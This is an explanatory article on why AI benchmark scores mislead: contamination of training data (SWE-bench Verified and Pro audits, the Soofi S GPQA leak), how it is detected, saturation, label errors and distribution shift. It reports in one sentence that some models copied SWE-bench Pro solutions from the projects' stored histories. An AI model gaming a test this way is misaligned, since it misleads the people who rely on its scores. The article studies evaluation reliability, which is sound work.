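- **Verbatim copies.** The training text contains the question word for word, perhaps with its answer.
- **Paraphrases.** The training text contains the same problem in other words or in another language. A program that searches for exact copies will miss it.
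- **Published solutions.** Somebody solved the problem in public before it became a test question. This is common in programming tests, whose creators often take their tasks from the history of real projects.
- **Practice on the same type of task.** The model trained on thousands of similar questions, but on none from the test.

If a model is trained on questions similar to those in the test, but not on the test questions themselves, its score is still a fair estimate of how it would do on more questions of that type. However, comparing two models can be unfair if only one of them was trained this way.

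Copies, paraphrases and solutions make the score itself too high. Suppose a model answers new questions correctly with probability p and questions it has seen with probability q. If a fraction c of the test was in its training data, its expected score is

p + c(q − p).

If a model correctly answers a share p = 60% of questions it hasn't seen and q = 95% of those it has, and a fraction c = 20% of the test was in its training data, it will score 67% on average, 7 points above its true score. A developer can estimate c by searching the training data. The gain from having seen a question, q − p, is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how the model would have done on that question without having seen it.

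### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks whose top ranks Xu and colleagues found statistically uncertain. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Each task starts with a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and with the change that the project's programmers made to fix it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. Two groups of tests that the model has not seen then check its change. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second checks that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if its change passes every test.

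The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faulty tasks. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. Developers soon quoted their Verified scores in nearly every major model release. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

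It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on a detail that the description did not require. One task from the project Pylint can be solved in many ways, but its tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
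- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics program SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. The audit probably missed tests so lenient that wrong solutions pass, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

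When a task's description omits something its tests require, success can be a sign of contamination, because the missing requirement may have come from the model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. That is knowledge of the answer to this particular task, though a human expert on Django might also have it.

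### Three models that remembered

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test how much GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall about each task. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, official solution and tests, and questioned each model for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach. Another model judged how much specific information came out. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answers away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the transcripts the company published.

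Some published examples are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the exact correction to a rule for valid usernames, which is hard to explain except by memorisation. GPT-5.2 was given part of a one-sentence bug report and produced the official fix, a two-line check for a missing username or password. It may have memorised the fix, but a good programmer could have guessed much of it.

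Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. The official fix deleted those lines, so they came from the old code, which a model receives during the test. The question also described the change. Opus had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but this example is weak evidence that it had memorised the solution.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. It also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this had added to any score. It argued for retiring the benchmark because of both this exposure and tests that demand details the task descriptions leave out. On such tests, a model that remembers the project has an advantage over one that only programs well, and near the top of the ranking few other points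 remained to be gained. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same.

It also advised benchmark creators to password-protect their files, and developers to use canary strings to filter their training data. A canary string is a unique run of characters that a creator puts in a test file so that developers can find and discard any page containing it. The method fails if someone copies a question without the string. It could not have removed the solutions to SWE-bench tasks, which were in the projects' own code before the benchmark existed.

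### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The same recall test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete official solution.

OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, and AI agents then examined each one by running its tests and reading its code. After a researcher checked the agents' findings, OpenAI counted 200 tasks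 as broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Given that figure, the top score of 80.3% looks odd. It means about 587 solved tasks, but on the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed what these tests required, or it may have already known. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

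Developers had noticed signs of memorisation before the audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it published the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a footnote about memorisation. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.7's scores on several versions of SWE-bench with a similar note. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the results of leak checks and a second score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI's audits fall short of this because the company has not published its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

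Some companies now report results on internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE". Keeping the questions secret should reduce contamination, but outsiders then cannot check the tests for faults.

### A practice set that contained the exam

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. The team published an unusually full account of its training data, and within days outsiders found questions from one of its own tests in the data.

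Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that questions from GPQA, a hard science test, entered their training data through a collection called QA-base. The team had meant QA-base to contain reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks have separate training and test files, and the program that built QA-base took whichever file had the label "train". GPQA has no training questions, and its creators published the whole test as one file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program therefore paraphrased the test questions, including those in the widely used GPQA Diamond subset, and machine translation produced German versions.

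The team had tracked its benchmark scores throughout this phase of training and noticed nothing wrong. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, which is 22 more right answers out of 198. It rose gradually, with no jump when the contaminated data came in, and some other scores rose as much or more, including the score on the programming test HumanEval, which rose by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues say that such slow inflation looks just like real improvement. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for this phase, and the GPQA questions were a small part of QA-base.

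Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same design but different training data, might have raised suspicion. Soofi S originally led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It led by only 1.1 points on the science part of MMLU and was 0.2 points behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. These differences would not have been proof, since chance can move a score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions by several points and Soofi S also led by 15 points on one mathematics test. Nobody can say how much of the GPQA score was real without retraining the model on clean data.

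Droste and colleagues searched the rest of QA-base and found three more tests with the same problem, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They removed GPQA from their results and withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included it. They also recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison, and the ranking did not change. Ellamind, a consortium partner, ran the model on its own private test data, and according to The Decoder this confirmed the results.

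The team now addresses the cause of the mistake by checking each training file against a list based on the benchmark's original publication. It also screens its data for runs of words that match its tests, but this screening would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions because they were paraphrases and translations.

### Searching for copies

The Soofi team's screening method is the standard way to look for contamination. A program splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and searches the training text for the same runs. A 50-word question has 43 of them, and if most appear in a single document, that document almost certainly contains the question. Short runs produce false alarms because they match stock phrases, while long ones miss copies with small edits. Even short runs can miss a reworded question. "Anna has three times as many marbles as Ben" and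 "Ben owns a third of the number Anna has" can be the same arithmetic problem, yet they share at most two words in a row.

To estimate how much copies of test questions in the training data raise a model's score, researchers can compare its accuracy on questions with and without close matches there. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and found gaps of 32 to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Some of that gap may arise because problems with many near-copies online tend to be standard exercises, which might be easier for a model even if those particular problems were not in its training data.

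Only someone with the training data can do this kind of search. In *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that most models have no public figures for overlap and that outsiders cannot measure it. The Soofi case shows what a search can find when the training data is public, but developers who publish their data are therefore also the most likely to have overlap discovered.

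### Asking the model to recite

Outsiders can still test what a model has memorised, for example by giving it the start of a test question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in the popular mathematics test MATH-500, reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time. It could not do this for any problem in a test published after its release, which rules out the possibility that the MATH-500 problems were simply predictable.

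OpenAI used a more elaborate version of the same idea when it questioned three models on SWE-bench Verified. The attacker could adapt its questions, which made it better at drawing out memorised material. But it also knew the answers and might have leaked them to the models, so OpenAI needed a judge to check for leaks.

A model that fails a recall test may still be contaminated. Developers train many models not to recite their training text, and a model can do better on a question it has seen even if it can't quote it. Passing a recall test is good evidence that the question was in the training data, but it does not show how much the model's score rose as a result.

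*Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) presents a set of mathematics problems for testing methods of detecting contamination, and concludes that contamination cannot be the only reason for language models' recent progress in mathematics.

### Twin tests

Another approach is to write a new set of questions as similar as possible to the old one, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. A model that had memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

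The best-known example for language models is GSM1k, which Scale AI built in 2024 as a counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and the team matched them to the originals in difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points between tests of this size. Several families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, as they would if they had partly memorised it.

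*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) uses the term "retro-holdout" for a test set built to match an existing one after the original has been released. The researchers built one to match part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Before using it, they checked whether the two sets were interchangeable, including whether people could tell old questions from new ones. They then tested twenty models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

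Scores may also drop on the new test just because its questions are harder, as Recht and colleagues' new photographs were. Comparing several models reduces this problem. Suppose two models score 80% on the old test, but on the new one the first scores 76% and the second 66%. Harder questions could explain why both scores fell, but they would normally affect two equally good models by similar amounts. The second model's additional 10-point drop is a reason to look at its training data.

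The Soofi report allows a rough comparison of this kind. Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano by 1.6 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MBPP, both of which have been online for years. On LBPP, a newer set of programming problems designed to avoid contamination, Soofi S scored 31.0% and Nemotron 38.1%. LBPP's problems are also meant to be harder, so the reversal may only mean that Nemotron is better at hard problems. Droste and colleagues list the LBPP result as a weakness of their model.

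### Tests dated after training

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training data ends. Ganhotra describes LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems and records when each appeared. Anyone who knows when a model's training data ends can therefore test it on later problems alone. A sudden drop in accuracy at that date suggests that the model had seen many of the earlier problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalled none of the later problems, which is the same type of result.

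Testing a model on problems published after its training data ends does not require a second, matched test set, but it has limits. Developers do not always say when their training data ends, and many update their models after release. New problems can be harder than old ones, or can be old ones with different names and numbers. A strict date limit may also leave few questions, which widens the margin of error. Each batch is useful only for a while, since developers will soon collect it to train their next models.

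A model with web access can also find answers online during the test, whatever the date of its training data.

### Unequal practice

Even if every copy of a test were removed from the training data, some models would still be better prepared for it than others. Hardt, in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares this to an exam that a weaker student passes by cramming while a better student does not prepare. To find out which student is better, an examiner has to adjust for how much each one prepared.

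In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the practice "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating. The Soofi team originally planned to do this with QA-base, using reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Developers add such data to make their models more useful, but a newer model may beat an older one mainly because its developer included more of it.

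To give every model the same practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune each one (train it a little further) on the same task examples before testing it. A model that has already been trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions gains little from this, while one that has not can catch up. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer and older models then follow the same curve on MMLU as they grow in scale. The researchers also looked at "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Most of the cases they examined largely disappeared after the adjustment, so the smaller models had apparently lacked practice more than ability.

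Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, different benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were supposed to measure similar skills. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before the training and 12% after it.

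Greater agreement between benchmarks makes a ranking on one more likely to hold on another, but the adjusted ranking is not right for every purpose. Zhang and colleagues recommend direct testing for people who plan to use a model without further training. Training every model on the same examples also does not remove the effect of contamination, because a model that has memorised the test answers can still reproduce them afterwards.

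A model's test score can depend heavily on which practice examples it was trained on. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples and found that its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection the examples came from. They also note that the practice questions that come with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU itself mostly tests knowledge. Many tests have no suitable training set.

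Wang and Heckel therefore let each model practise on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The method has two stages:

1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It answers each remaining question many times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

In one experiment, models that had practised on half of the MATH-500 test did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that they had learned the task and not just the questions they had practised on.

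They then looked at models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason better. In the published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After every model had been trained with the new method, the gap almost disappeared. One exception, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their results support the narrower claim that a short period of practice can produce most of the same gain. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, as did several of the methods they were comparing, so the original model may have learned the same skill during it. Memory is another complication on MATH-500, because the model could recite more than half of the problems. Memory cannot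 be the whole explanation, because the gap was also small on AIME, a school mathematics contest, and half of those questions date from 2025, after the model's release.

### Saturated tests

People sometimes take nearly identical high scores among the best models as a sign of contamination. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined this pattern across 60 language-model benchmarks in their ICML paper, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the leading models and those models score close to its apparent maximum.

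The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

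Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise creators not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. One more or one fewer saturated benchmark among those four would have changed the group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The study also measured saturation at only one point in time, which is indirect evidence of how fast the benchmarks became saturated.

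The index depends heavily on how it counts test size. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. If the first model scores 91% and the fifth 89% on 10,000 questions, the index is calculated as if there were 100 questions and comes out at 0.80, which counts as highly saturated. With the full 10,000 it would be practically zero, because a 2-point gap is clear on a test that large. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their category.

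Even a perfect measure of saturation would not reveal its cause. The leading models may all have mastered the task, in which case a private test would saturate just as a public one does. A small test can make models of different ability look equally good, and errors in the answer key can limit all their scores to the same level. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt to a fixed type of test even if no questions leak, which would explain why older benchmarks are more saturated. But models have also had longer to improve on older benchmarks, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

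A benchmark can also be contaminated without being saturated. Soofi S was trained on paraphrases of GPQA Diamond questions and still got more than half of the benchmark's questions wrong.

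## Whether the test set represents the task

A test score estimates how well a model does on the population that the test cases came from. Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays scores 95% on a large, private, unused test set from one hospital. The score is good evidence of how the program will do on more X-rays of that kind. A buyer usually wants to know how it will do under different conditions, such as at another hospital next year.

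Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning and found the same failures in many fields. They distinguish a task, such as recognising animals in photographs, from a learning problem, which is one particular dataset with one scoring rule. Internal validity means the result is right for the learning problem, and overfitting to a reused test set damages it. External validity means the result carries over to the task, or to other datasets meant to represent it. A benchmark can have perfect labels, no leaks and a million test cases, and still lack external validity because its cases differ from the ones people care about.

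### Several images of one patient

Pavão's warning about splitting one patient's cell images between the training and test sets applies to any data that comes in groups. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of such a split in a public collection of brain scans. Its 3,064 images show three kinds of tumour and are slices from only 233 patients.

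Li and Oluwadare trained four standard image networks on two splits of the data. One split kept all of a patient's slices on the same side, and the other divided the slices at random, with the same number of images and mix of tumours. Accuracy, averaged over the three tumour types, was 92.5 to 94.6% on new patients and 96.7 to 98.2% when patients overlapped, a gain of 3.2 to 4.6 points depending on the network. ResNet50's error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%, so the random split understated its error rate on new patients by more than two-thirds. The random split also made ResNet50's confidence look better matched to its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.3 points instead of 3.2.

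They then kept the test images fixed and swapped some training images for other slices of the test patients. This follow-up did not settle whether the networks recognised individual anatomy or something else that slices from one patient share, such as the scanner settings. Either way, the split by patient gives the better estimate of how a network will do on new patients.

The effect can be far larger. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites work by Bussola and colleagues on images of tissue slides, divided into small tiles. Scores rose by up to 41 points when tiles from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

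Researchers have known for years that images of the same patient or object can end up in both the training and test sets, but many still do not guard against this. A review of dental imaging, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split the data by patient. Outside medicine, *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of programs that sort photographs of rubbish. None made sure that all photographs of the same item stayed on the same side of the split. Twenty split the data by image without any grouping, and nine did not describe the split.

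Removing images that overlap with the training data may leave little of an old benchmark. Kooklan, the entrant in the muscle ultrasound contest, wanted to compare the entry's measuring program with human experts on a separate public benchmark of 35 images, but an audit found that 26 showed the same tissue as images in the contest's training data. On the remaining nine, the program's error was 0.213 and two experts differed from two others by 0.218, but nine images are too few to rank methods.

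### Clues that give the answer away

Even with a clean split, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Liao and colleagues describe programs trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, so a program could score well by detecting the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant cases, which were untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

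A clue can also come from the way a dataset was put together. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examines the most widely used public collection of brain scans for tumour detection. Its creator merged three older collections. One of them, the collection that Li and Oluwadare studied, contains only patients with tumours, so anything that reveals which collection an image came from is a hint about the diagnosis.

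Vangala and colleagues tested how well technical details of each file, such as its size, dimensions and compression settings, could predict whether a scan showed a tumour. A simple program trained only on these details reached 95.9% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), about as well as ResNet networks trained on the scans themselves. The networks received only pixels resized to a standard grid, not the file details, but the framing, brightness or resizing of the images may still carry traces of their origin. The result does not prove that the networks used such traces, but it makes a score near 96% poor evidence that a network has learned to recognise tumours.

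Removing duplicates would not have exposed this. In the training set, 28.8% of the brain collection's official test images had a near-identical copy, yet removing them lowered the networks' accuracy by only 0.9 points on average. By contrast, Liao and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, in which performance fell by up to 14% after researchers removed duplicates. In the brain collection, most of the other test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace also shared a patient with the training set, and the hint from the source remained in all of them.

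### Answering without the picture

Researchers can easily check whether the text of a picture-and-text test contains clues to the answers by removing the pictures. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about school science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Guessing among AI2D's four options would give 25%.

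*MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. For every model and benchmark in its comparison, accuracy without the images was greater than the increase from adding them. Treating the full score as a measure of visual ability therefore credits the model for questions that did not require the images. A high ratio does not prove that a model cannot use images, since it may still use them when they are available.

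Models can answer some questions about images without seeing them, either from knowledge or from patterns in how the questions were written. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a model on the text of part of a test, without images, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding whose questions follow templates, this raised a small model's score by 17.9 points, so the questions contained patterns that a model could learn and reuse. The same training helped little on MMMU, even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o probably relied more on knowledge of the subjects there. Designers can use this method to find exploitable questions before releasing a test. Removing such questions from VSI-Bench cut a trained model's score without images from 44.7% to 32.0%.

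Models can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained to do this scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. They scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag that had seemed less prone to this problem when researchers tested it with models not trained to answer this way.

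*BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which a model sees the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, but not the question. The model could pick the can because it is the only drink. It could also work out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the world. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues for this reason that success from the options alone is not enough to show that a test is bad, and that researchers should read the model's reasoning to see how it chose. Either way, the score does not measure the ability the test is named for, which is answering the question asked.

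Test writers can write questions that need the picture. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without. Without the media, it solved only four tasks on all three attempts. It solved another 63 once or twice, often because the question had only two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it.

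### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Mistakes in the answer key can also make a score a poor guide to the task, as SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests did. In image recognition, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's evaluation images, allowing more than one per image where several fitted. It then scored the models and the original labels against the new ones. Several models already agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Among the weaker half of the models, an extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, but the two scores were less closely related among the stronger half. By then, rank among the top models depended partly on how well they predicted ImageNet's choice of label.

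Many of those choices were arbitrary. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels. The original challenge tried to account for this by giving each model five guesses. But for a picture of a dog on a street, a model could make five reasonable guesses, such as three similar breeds, a mailbox and a street sign, and still be marked wrong.

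Random errors in the answer key distort scores much more than rankings. If an organiser replaced 20% of the labels in a 1,000-class test with random ones, a model with 80% accuracy would drop to about 64% and a model with 75% to about 60%. The gap would shrink from 5 points to 4, but the better model would still lead. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. If the people who wrote the key always confused two breeds of dog, a model that had learned the same confusion from the training labels would beat one that told the breeds apart.

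### A new hospital

The last kind of failure, distribution shift, can occur even if the benchmark's creators made no mistake. It is a systematic difference between the cases in a test set and the cases a model is given elsewhere, and it can arise from new equipment, different locations or the passing of time.

Camelyon17 is a collection of small images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, and a model has to decide whether each contains tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on images from some of the hospitals, then tested them on new images from those hospitals and from one not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at the new one. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so some of these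 models were useless at the new hospital, and their ordinary test scores did not distinguish them from the ones that still worked.

Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, but randomly altering the training images to make them more varied reduced it. Even success at one new hospital is limited evidence that a model will work at the next. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites the argument that hospitals should repeat the validation wherever they use a model.

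How people choose test cases can also cause a shift. ImageNet's creators had workers confirm that each candidate photograph showed the right object, which favours typical, easily recognised examples. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt describe a counterpart whose images were selected by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on it.

### Rankings on new data

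In the ImageNet replication, scores fell by more than ten points while the models' ranking hardly changed. Miller and colleagues examined how general this pattern is. They trained models on one dataset, tested each on new cases from the same source and on cases from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and over 100,000 evaluations.

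The models fell close to a straight line on many pairs of datasets when their accuracies were converted to the probit scale (standard deviations on a bell curve). R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
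| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects with new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

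On CIFAR-10 and several of the other datasets, making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the same line relating old-test scores to new-test scores. In these experiments, higher scores on the old test reliably came with higher scores on the new one.

A high R² is weaker evidence about the ranking of models at the top of a leaderboard. Even when R² is 0.984, the typical distance from the line is about 13% of the spread among all the models, including some very poor ones. Two top models whose scores differ by less than that distance could easily change places.

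### Why there is a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear:

- Describe each case by d numbers. Cases of the two classes form round clouds centred on the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction.
- A linear classifier looks at one direction, θ (of length 1), and checks which side of zero a case lies on. Its accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/σ, the distance from the middle of a cloud to the dividing line, in standard deviations.
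- In the new data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The classifier's new accuracy on the probit scale is (α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ).
- With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, and θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. For d = 100,000 that is 0.003, so the second term nearly vanishes.

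This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy (2 standard deviations) drops to 91.9% (1.4), and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%, so their ranking stays the same.

The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to whatever distinguishes the models. If a new hospital's stain changed a colour that some models relied on and others ignored, models with equal scores at the old hospital would score differently at the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images breaks the pattern in a similar way. Natural images vary far more in some respects than in others, and uniform noise changes those proportions. R² was only 0.44 with uniform noise but rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues made the noise vary in the same way as the images, as their theory predicts.

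### ImageNot

*Accuracy on the Line* tested trained models on new data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead asked whether researchers would have picked the same designs if the field had spent the 2010s competing on a different dataset.

Researchers built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but differed in most other ways. None of its classes was in ImageNet. A program selected the images from a huge web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

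Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new images, from AlexNet (2012) to networks of the early 2020s. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both, and the relative gains across all nine had a correlation of 0.99 between the datasets.

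Researchers who know the expected order can tune a disappointing model until it ranks where they expect. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the number of tuning runs in advance and gave every design the same budget. Some neighbouring designs still scored too close together to rank with confidence, and ranking nine landmark designs is easier than ranking the closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard. Both datasets also pose the same kind of problem, naming the object in a web photograph. For that kind of problem, the result is strong evidence that ImageNet's rankings reflected the designs rather than its particular pictures.

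### Where rankings change

Ranking models by ImageNet accuracy is less dependable for images that are less like web photographs. Liao and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which training on ImageNet first helped networks, but networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays. *LOVM* (2023) compares models that match pictures with text. Ranking these models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every purpose, so it misses changes in order between datasets, especially on unusual images and on tasks other than classification.

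Differences in training data are one likely reason. In *Accuracy on the Line*, most of the models that fell on the same line had been trained on the same dataset. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest, so two models with equal scores on familiar cameras could score differently on new ones.

Large language models differ in their training data too, so their rankings may not be as stable as those of the ImageNet years. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that benchmarks often rank language models differently, though less so when every model is first fine-tuned on the same data for that benchmark. Most published leaderboards don't include this step. No language-model counterpart of ImageNot has shown that a ranking holds when all the questions are replaced.

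### Adding up many tasks

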